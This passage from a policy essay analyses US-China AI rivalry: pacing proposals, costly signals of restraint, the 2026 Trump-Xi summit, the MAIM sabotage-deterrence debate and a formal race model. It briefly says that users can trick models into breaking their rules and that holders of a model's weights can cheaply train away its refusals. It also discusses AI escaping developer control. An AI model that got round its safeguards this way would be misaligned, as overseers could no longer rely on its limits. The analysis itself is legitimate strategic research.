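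Giving outside evaluators access is a better signal. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports, so the arrangement would be risky for a company hiding careless practices. But METR can only establish whether Anthropic builds its models carefully. Chen Yixin worried that someone would use American models against Chinese infrastructure, and a carefully built model could still be very effective for that purpose.

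In the November sequel, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people in charge), and pacing. He suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. A company that secretly wanted to race would lose nothing by asking for this law unless Congress passed it, because the law would then bind the company along with its competitors. His position on China barely changed. He praised the White House for agreeing to an incident hotline with Beijing, but still wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

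### What a slowdown would cost the United States

Two researchers who favour pacing, or at least think it feasible, have tried to show that the United States would lose little by it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. More computing power lets a country run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel, so Parrack thinks this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research.

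The ChinaTalk analysis reaches a similar conclusion by estimating how much Chinese developers gain from following American ones. It compares them to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding behind the leader. They can distil American models, copy proven methods, and read about promising techniques. The analysis estimates that without these advantages China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink American companies' lead but probably not eliminate it. If the companies instead held finished models back for six months of extra testing, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might not shrink.

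These arguments could persuade Washington to slow down without waiting for China, but they also mean that Beijing would learn less from the slowdown. The United States could accept a pause that preserved its lead as readily if it wanted to stay ahead permanently as if it wanted only to avoid accidents. Chinese developers might even be worse off, since a safety delay that deprived them of new models would have much the same effect as the defences against distillation that Washington already recommends. Beijing would learn much about American intentions only if Washington accepted a narrower lead, which Amodei's plan is designed to avoid.

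A slowdown could still make both countries safer if it prevented an accident. Chinese officials would benefit from fewer runaway agents on the internet even if they didn't trust the people who had slowed down.

### How a state could promise restraint

The most detailed study of American reassurance, by Patell and Guest, starts from a more extreme case, in which one country gains a "decisive strategic advantage" and can win every contest of power indefinitely. Some researchers expect the first country with AI better than people at nearly all mental work to gain this advantage. Patell and Guest are sceptical, partly because that country would also have to keep a rival's retaliation to a level it could bear.

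Even an uncertain rival might accept some risk of nuclear war to stop the United States from using frontier AI to destroy it, so Washington has a selfish reason to promise restraint. Restraint differs from pacing, which means slowing development, because the United States could build the technology at full speed and promise only not to use it to destroy another state.

Two problems make the promise hard to believe. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is that intentions change. A rival might trust the current American leaders but not their successors, and might not trust even the current ones once they had overwhelming power. These problems undermine most ordinary costly signals.

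A stronger promise would remove the option. If American AI systems could not design a war-winning weapon, or would refuse to even when the government ordered them to, a rival that was sure of this would have nothing to fear from them. But this would be hard to verify. The rival would have to confirm that every system it knew about was harmless and that no secret system existed, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Users can often trick models into breaking their rules, and anyone who holds a model's parameters can cheaply train its refusals away. Even a model that always refused to design a weapon might help with research that led to one, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

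Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weaker measures. The table includes two of their more speculative ideas, chips held abroad and purely defensive weapons.

| Measure | What it would cost a government that did not mean it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that define how American models behave | Some embarrassment and delay if it removed the rule | Developers cannot reliably make models obey |
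| Build limits into AI chips | Some dangerous abilities | The technology may be several years away |
| Tell more of Congress about secret AI weapons | Secrecy, and perhaps support at home | Rivals may conclude that such weapons are coming |
| Consult Congress before a first strike | A political fight if the president ignored it | A covert or very fast attack might escape the law |
| Keep American AI chips in a country Washington does not control | The chips, if the host seized or destroyed them | A much stronger United States might take them back |
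| Build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | The use of those weapons in a first strike | Designers must teach a machine to recognise an attack |

The reach of war powers legislation depends heavily on its wording. One failed bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An hour-long attack by AI systems would meet neither condition. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can also limit notice of covert action to eight members of Congress, so most legislators would have no chance to object.

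The chips held abroad come closest to passing the cost test. If Washington deposited money with a third party and got it back after ten years, an aggressive government could wait for the repayment and then attack. Washington could leave chips abroad indefinitely, because American companies could still use them over the internet, and the host country could destroy them at any time if Washington broke its word. Chinese developers are already in a similar position, though not by choice, because they rent Nvidia chips in South-East Asia and Washington can cut off their access. It is hard to imagine an American president accepting this voluntarily, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely today.

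### How a rival's doubts help

Washington would have less to prove to a rival with ordinary doubts about whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use one to destroy anyone. If the rival expects to catch up later, the promise has to last only until then.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival would risk war only if it put its chance of destruction above 5 per cent. It sees a 30 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 40 per cent chance that Washington would use it. Its chance of destruction is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 per cent. If American measures cut the last figure to 30 per cent, the total would fall to 4.5 per cent and the rival would hold back. A rival that was certain of the first two points would start at 40 per cent, and Washington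 would have to bring that down to 5 per cent to get the same result.

Talk of a winner-takes-all race makes it harder to convince Beijing that an American lead is safe. When Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins", or Amodei warns of the danger of a Chinese lead, Chinese officials have more reason to believe that the leading country will gain a decisive advantage. Amodei's warning can have this effect even if he is right about the danger.

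Patell and Guest answer two general objections. The first is that companies build frontier AI, so government promises miss the point. They reply that the government can buy what companies build, that government and companies may grow closer, and that rivals may assume they are close already. The reaction to Amodei supports this last point, since *Global Times* treated a chief executive's essay as an American plan to contain China a month after the White House had been in court against his company. The second objection is that Washington should not make concessions to adversaries. They answer that avoiding a war with a major power is worth a lot to the United States, which at times in the Cold War designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning.

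The study's proposed measures would probably not reassure a rival that is convinced the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. They work best on a rival that is already fairly relaxed.

### What the two presidents agreed

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September, 12 days after Amodei's essay. Trump opposed new rules. He had played down calls for the government to slow AI, and wrote before the summit that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", adding that this was China's position too. Xi, however, said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

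An insincere leader could easily have used Xi's phrase, because few governments would argue for letting AI escape human control and Xi did not attach the phrase to any limit on Chinese developers. He has also called for a framework to govern AI among developing countries, with China as a pioneer of open-source AI, which would give China influence as well as responsibilities. China's open-weight models do more to reassure outsiders, because American researchers can test them, though releasing them is mainly a commercial choice.

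Trump's refusal to restrain American companies is easier to believe than a promise to restrain them would have been. It also weakened Amodei's offer, because only the government could negotiate the pace of AI development with Beijing, and Trump had said he wanted to win.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists the summit's results on AI. The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) largely reproduces the fact sheet.

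Those clauses do not support any claim that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. They contain no limit on what either country may build, no common safety standard and no penalty. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalls that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The document containing the clauses is more specific about trade. It records that China will import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in each of the next two years, which can be checked against customs data.

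Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Six days later Washington released the chip rule that his department had helped to write. Beijing was again being offered cooperation on safety by someone who was also restricting its computing power, but this time that person had the authority to do both.

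Whether the AI dialogue has taken place depends partly on whether the presidents' own meeting counts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due on 17 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had treated the promised exchange as the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, the exchange took place on schedule on 19 November, and the Chinese account of it included a promise of more cooperation on AI. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials or technical experts, or any joint result on testing, by early December.

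The incident channel is also unfinished. Neither side has said publicly who would staff it, how serious an incident must be to require a warning, or how the recipient should respond. A government that did not mean to cooperate could accept the channel and never use it. Using it honestly would be risky. If Washington warned that an American model had escaped its developer's control, it would be admitting a failure to a rival and might reveal what the model could do. Beijing would therefore learn more about American intentions from the first such warning than from the agreement to set up the channel, as would Washington about Chinese intentions from a first Chinese warning.

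## The proposal to deter by threatening sabotage

The agreement Trump and Xi reached in September 2026 leaves both countries free to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Eighteen months earlier, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, had described how each country could keep the other from building it alone by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. Neither MOFCOM nor the US Treasury has threatened anything over AI that is nearly as severe as sabotage.

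### The argument for MAIM

The argument has four steps:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons so much faster than anyone else that it could overpower every rival, perhaps even those with nuclear arms. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone.
2. Rivals could not trust that country to hold back, so they would treat its attempt as a threat to their survival.
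3. Rivals are able to disrupt the attempt.
4. A country that foresees all this will not make an outright bid for dominance.

Whether one country could overpower the rest depends more on how far ahead it is than on when it reaches superintelligence. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that the gap would ever be large, since China trailed by only about six months and could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied in September that a small lead could grow quickly during an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research carried out entirely by AI systems. They quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has imagined doing a decade's research in a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

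Even a very large lead in AI might not enable a state to disarm a nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites James Fearon, the theorist of costly signals, as arguing that countermeasures could thwart such an attempt and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. But a government might still take precautions against defeat without being certain of it.

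The claim that rivals can disrupt an attempt depends on how companies build frontier models today. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, that most developers have lax security, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on research.

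*Superintelligence Strategy* both predicts that states will behave this way and recommends that they make the resulting standoff more stable. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is bad. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a world of threatened sabotage as a possible default that countries could drift into without choosing it. According to that paper, this world would probably be safer than an open arms race, but countries could still build AI that escaped their control.

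### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's unfinished AI project before the rival has attacked anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They expect it to hold for only some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

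The threatened response would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the targeted country a chance to stop. It also suits an attacker that does not know whether milder measures will work.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, enough weapons survive to strike back, the counterstrike would almost certainly succeed, the weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. They conclude that MAIM clearly lacks four of these: an obvious trigger, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding. They consider it doubtful that MAIM has the other three.

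Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong test, because a state that plans to act first does not need weapons that can survive an attack, and it can deter a rival from pursuing superintelligence even if the rival never learns who sabotaged its project. That answers some of the seven points. But such a state has to recognise the danger correctly before it acts, whereas a state that retaliates can wait until the missiles are in the air.

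In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND rejects the proposal. He argues that peace during the Cold War rested on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides would depend on their ability to strike first.

### Seven conditions for a working threat

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would prefer to prevent superintelligence altogether, tested the proposal in *Refining MAIM* (2025) against a checklist from general deterrence theory. The table compares MIRI's findings with the responses in Hendrycks and Khoja's later essay.

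| Condition | MIRI's finding | Hendrycks and Khoja's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The target cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the line | Unmet: a recursion is too close to the end, and a country can approach it in small steps | Most projections allow months or years, and states can agree on earlier lines |
| The threatener can monitor the line | Unmet: a foreign government would depend heavily on spies | Inspections and other checks can develop under the pressure of the threat |
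| The threatener can communicate the line | Unmet: the paper does not define it precisely | A recursion is clear enough to start with, and talks can refine it |
| The threatener is able to act | Doubtful: sabotage would probably only delay a project | Projects are exposed today, and delay is useful |
| The threatener is willing to act | Doubtful for open attacks | States will defend themselves against domination, and norms will change |
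| The cost outweighs the gain | Doubtful without wider punishment | Guarding against sabotage is itself expensive |
| The target weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain: fear could make leaders cautious or reckless | No state would seek dominance at all costs if it expected this response |

MIRI thinks the proposal's main flaw is that it lacks a clear line for when sabotage would follow. If Washington forbade China to let AI conduct research without people, a Chinese company could approach that limit while building an ordinary product, because a model that is good at programming is also likely to be good at AI research. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will do, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training. Washington would therefore find it hard to judge how close the company was to the limit, and Chinese officials would have the same difficulty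 with an American company.

The paper suggests that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because the threat works only if the state can tell when a rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to tell. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

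MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Governments can measure both, and Washington already measures computing power under its chip rule of November 2026. An earlier line would leave more time to respond, but MIRI accepts that it would also delay useful AI. The two governments would also be much harder to persuade, because both want more chips and data centres. Few officials in either capital have asked for a ban on fully automated research, let alone on building computers.

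### Seeing the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to think that neither country could watch the other well enough for deterrence to work. Chips, computing power and data centres are imperfect guides to progress, because better algorithms can make up for a lack of them. A breakthrough might come too quickly for an intelligence agency to understand it in time. Development is spread across many companies and locations. Spying on a rival's progress also looks much like stealing its technology, so monitoring could itself cause a crisis.

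His main example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost much less to develop than the leading American models and surprised senior officials in two administrations. The dispute over Kimi K3 suggests that American officials' knowledge of Chinese AI development had not improved much by July 2026, since the White House was still unsure where Moonshot had trained the model.

A false alarm or a missed warning could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, Washington sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a superintelligence project and attacks. In another, American spies miss a new model design, and China builds superintelligence unopposed. A government that fears missing the signs will tend to act on weaker evidence, and its rival, knowing this, may strike first.

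Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say the danger would exist in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They recommend talks, inspections and agreed stages of escalation to reduce the risk. This is a fair reply to someone who blames MAIM for the race, but a less convincing defence of the threat, because a government that has announced it will sabotage certain projects will find it harder to do nothing when it thinks it sees one.

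A rival might also have accurate information but fail to grasp what it means. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over seemingly harmless research. But they think a government that saw an "intelligence explosion" under way, with AI rapidly improving itself, might risk nuclear war to stop it, as Washington did over Cuba in 1962.

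Hendrycks and Khoja have more trust in intelligence professionals. They argue that agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake, and that ideas about what is acceptable can change quickly. For example, mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their point about the agencies is reasonable, but preparing an operation is very different from persuading a president or the Politburo to order it.

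American companies have since given foreign governments more information. Amodei wrote in a public essay in September that AI was speeding up its own development, so Chinese officials could learn this without spying. That trend brings AI closer to the recursion that MAIM would forbid. It also supports the worry about small steps, since AI's share of the research has grown without a single day when a rival would obviously have had to intervene.

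### How much delay sabotage would buy

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that the threat of sabotage may fail to deter a country even if it is completely believable. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a country that gives up its programme suffers "essentially the same costs" as one whose rival destroys it, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

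Some invented figures show how strong this argument is. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and would have to spend another 10 to finish it, while stopping now would gain it nothing. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, the expected gain from continuing is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the government continues. It would stop only if sabotage had more than a 90 per cent chance of working, or more than 99 per cent if it valued superintelligence at 1,000. Now suppose the rival would also inflict a further loss of 15 as punishment whenever it sabotaged the project. With the original figures, this adds an expected loss of 0.8 × 15 = 12 and lowers the expected gain to −2, so the government stops.

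Deterrence theorists call a threat to make an attempt fail "denial" and a threat to inflict harm in response "punishment". Denial is usually less likely to escalate, because it does not require attacking unrelated targets. MIRI fears that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, since sabotage alone would rarely be reliable enough. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games on superintelligence that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The sample was small, and the players were not the people who would make these decisions in a real crisis.

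A government that hates losing might stop sooner than the arithmetic implies. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM can be worthwhile even if it does not stop superintelligence. If a country knows that rivals will sabotage the riskiest methods, it has a reason to choose safer ones. If it decides to protect its projects instead, it has less to spend on research, and other countries can infer a good deal about its intentions from its determination to press on. This weakens the RAND objection but also claims less for MAIM, because slowing a rival and exposing its motives is useful but falls short of deterring everyone from trying.

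### The danger of a wider war

The target of a sabotage threat can threaten retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering such an attack on an American AI project would have to weigh the danger of American dominance against that of nuclear war, and might prefer to risk American dominance. If American leaders expected that, they would not believe China's threat.

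Mazarr calls the threat not credible for the more practical reason that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr also thinks the threat might make a country race faster, because it could probably prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence before its rival acted. RAND's 2025 commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

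Hendrycks and Khoja reply that trying to gain total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotaging the attempt is self-defence. They expect escalation in any case if states are rational and do not cooperate, and think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Their argument about who is to blame may be sound, but the target would have to accept it while under attack, and an American president who believed the country was merely training a commercial model would not accept it.

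The two sides of this debate also give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protective measures that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because MAIM depends on each state remaining vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it. Mazarr would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Either country could break its promise with little penalty, but a well-protected industry would depend less on the promise being kept.

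Protection also has a drawback, because it can remove a rival's less violent options. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer mutual deterrence to a race, but warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay says that stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. By that reasoning, if Washington protected models better against theft, as Amodei asks, China would lose one of its less violent ways to avoid falling behind.

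### One estimate of the odds

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who co-wrote the sceptical essay of April 2025, later quantified the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The paper assumes the United States is ahead and breaks the prediction into three claims, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Claim | Probability | Probability that it and all earlier claims are true |
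|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

The final figure is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 25.2 per cent. Delaney describes the claims as largely independent, but the multiplication is valid even if they are not, because the second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier claims being true.

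On the same figures, there is a 42 per cent chance that China's attacks cause a serious delay, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States then refuses to back down. The chance of both, which Delaney does not calculate, is about 17 per cent, or two such cases for every three in which MAIM restrains the United States. That need not mean a world war, since the United States might move its projects somewhere safer.

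The result is sensitive to small changes in the probability given to each claim. If each claim were 50 per cent likely, the result would be 12.5 per cent, and if each were 80 per cent likely, it would be about 51 per cent. The second claim also counts only delays caused by attacks. If China's threat deterred Washington from racing at all, MAIM would have worked without an attack, but that claim would still be false. The 25 per cent figure is one researcher's judgement and is most useful for showing where people disagree.

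Delaney separates this forecast from the question of whether MAIM is desirable. Someone who thinks developers will probably lose control of superintelligence unless they slow down a great deal might accept some risk of war to force a delay, while someone who thinks developers can keep control, and who fears nuclear war more, would not.

### Whether the line can be vague

Governments usually do not specify exactly what would make them carry out a threat, and Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can work with the same ambiguity. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. Laws also work despite containing undefined words such as "reasonable". Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which does not know exactly what would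 lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft but is more careful because of the uncertainty.

In these examples, unlike in AI research, a country gives up little by staying well clear of the line. Moscow loses very little by leaving the American grid alone. A country that stayed well clear of automated AI research would give up much of the progress that it and its companies want, so it will keep testing where the line is. A government also knows when it has ordered an attack on a power grid, whereas a company could cross a line in AI research before anyone in its government noticed.

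A vague trigger would do even more harm under MAIM than in trade, although a state could safely keep its method of sabotage secret. A rival that did not know what would provoke an attack could comply only by stopping altogether. American officials who misread MOFCOM's "if the US persists" in November risked only a trade penalty, but a similar mistake under MAIM could start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line cannot be arbitrarily vague, and they reject "AGI", a common term for AI that matches people at most mental work, as too empty to use. They would begin with a rough line and clarify it through continuing talks. If the talks failed, the rival would learn from the first acts of sabotage that it had gone too far. But it can learn this only if it realises that someone has sabotaged its project, and preferably knows who and why. This is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Khoja's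 earlier claim that MAIM does not depend on attribution. An unexplained failure in a data centre may slow a project, but the developer cannot learn from it which research to avoid.

Beijing would have particular trouble making a verbal warning credible because, as Delaney notes, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Washington might mistake a real one for a bluff, and the sabotage itself could then be the first signal that American officials took seriously.

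### What the two governments have said

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have endorsed MAIM or publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI programme. Mazarr found earlier in the year that neither seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed that they were ahead and would stay ahead, while most Chinese experts expected a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

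Trump and Xi have each accepted part of the case for the proposal. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI "wins" resembles the paper's warning about dominance, but he concludes that the United States should race. Xi warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" over AI, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. The next month he called for international cooperation, though China has rejected calls to slow down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that hurried regulation would make the United States "lose the race to China".

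The threats the two governments have made over AI concern sanctions, export licences and lists of companies. Chip controls slow a rival's AI development, and MIRI mentions them as the only such measure already in use. But Washington imposes them continuously and has never offered to lift them if China stops pursuing superintelligence. Either government could have secret plans to disrupt the other's data centres, as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect of any competent military. Such plans might be useful in a crisis, but they cannot deter a rival that does not suspect they exist.

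## What threats do to the race and to the risk of escalation

The threats that Washington and Beijing have made, over sanctions, minerals and chips, are far milder than sabotage, but they can still affect how fast each country develops AI and how likely a dispute is to grow. These two effects need not go together. China's rare earth controls of October 2025 led to a truce within three weeks, so they arguably eased that dispute. They also gave Washington more reason to pay for mines and refineries at home, just as American chip controls had given Beijing a reason to pay for chip factories. If this spending makes either country less dependent on the other, that country will have less to lose in a later dispute.

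### Firmness can deter or provoke

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two accounts of how conflicts start. In the deterrence model, an ambitious state tests its rivals and sees concessions as weakness, so firmness keeps the peace. The usual example is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each state's precautions frighten the other, so firmness produces the hostility it was supposed to prevent. The usual example is the lead-up to war in 1914.

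The spiral model adds a psychological reason why the security dilemma is hard to escape. Leaders know their own intentions are defensive and assume their rivals know it too, so they interpret a rival's alarm as a sign of bad intentions. Jervis did not think either model was right in general. Which one fits depends on what the other state wants, and the two sides of the argument usually disagree about that.

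The deterrence model predicts that costly retaliation will bring restraint from the other side, and that restraint will invite more pressure. The spiral model predicts the opposite. The record supports both to some extent. After China imposed its rare earth controls, Washington suspended its ownership rule and avoided listing Chinese companies for about a year, which looks like deterrence. But China imposed those controls in response to the ownership rule, and Trump first reacted to them by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff, which looks more like a spiral that both sides then stopped.

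The events of 2026 are no easier to classify. New American restrictions soon followed China's retaliation in June, but in November Washington announced plans for tariffs the day after China extended its suspension of the minerals ban. The tariffs were aimed at many countries, and officials must have begun preparing them well before the extension. But a Chinese official who believed in the deterrence model could still call the announcement proof that restraint leads to more pressure.

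The order of events can't settle the question, because agencies act on their own schedules. Each government's behavior when it has nothing to gain in bargaining would be better evidence. Chen Yixin's proposals after the release of Mythos were almost entirely defensive, which suggests fear more than ambition, though a government with ambitions would also want secure networks. The best test, which neither government has tried, would be to offer the other side a reassurance that is hard to fake and see whether it relaxes.

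Trade and technology may also fit different models. Fear of losing rare earths can deter Washington from imposing a new sanction, while fear of falling behind makes both countries develop AI faster. Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments might develop and deploy AI more and more recklessly to keep pace with the United States. That kind of spiral could do great harm even if no country attacked another.

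### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how such recklessness could arise among developers who all understand the danger. Its model has *n* teams, which could be companies or countries. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so it can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

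A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ shows how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities tend to be far apart, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

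The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its average payoff is *s* if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if it loses, a difference of *se*, so the higher chance of winning adds ε*se*/μ to its expected payoff. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes its own project riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and if this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 would both choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

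When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best two. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken. If it chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of avoiding a disaster. If the runner-up accepts defeat, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It accepts defeat when *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

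In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability *x* and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race between two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
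| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to do the same or lose. Without this knowledge, a team behaves like an average team, for which the extra risk is less often worth taking. Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer in every case, and having fewer teams makes it safer in most cases.

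Developers today have some knowledge of how capable the teams are. Kimi K3, for example, topped a public leaderboard for one kind of coding within a day of its release, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). The relevant columns are therefore the two on the right, which cover private and public knowledge. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity between the teams is high and ability matters a lot, but it can be safer when enmity is low and ability matters less.

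The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts. In it, every cut in safety adds the same amount of speed, each team makes only one choice, and no team can negotiate with or attack a rival.

### Where a threat would enter the model

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include threats, but they could affect two of its variables, capability and enmity. Once in force, a restriction changes capability. If chip controls slow the runner-up and widen the gap from 0.3 to 0.4, the leader can take more precautions, which is essentially Amodei's case for keeping the American lead as large as possible. But a hostile dispute may also increase enmity. If enmity was 0.6 before the controls, the leader's safety level was 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If the dispute raises enmity to 1, the safety level falls to 0.4/1, or 0.4, despite the wider gap.

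A threat could instead reduce the value of winning. Suppose every team expects that whoever succeeds will suffer a penalty of *p*. The runner-up would get only (*s* − Δ)(1 − *p*) from overtaking, so the leader can raise its safety to Δ(1 − *p*)/(*e* − *p*), provided that *e* is larger than *p*. With a gap of 0.3, enmity of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.2, safety rises from 0.6 to 0.8. With *e* = 1, however, the penalty makes no difference, because a runner-up that considers defeat as bad as a disaster will try to overtake for any reward.

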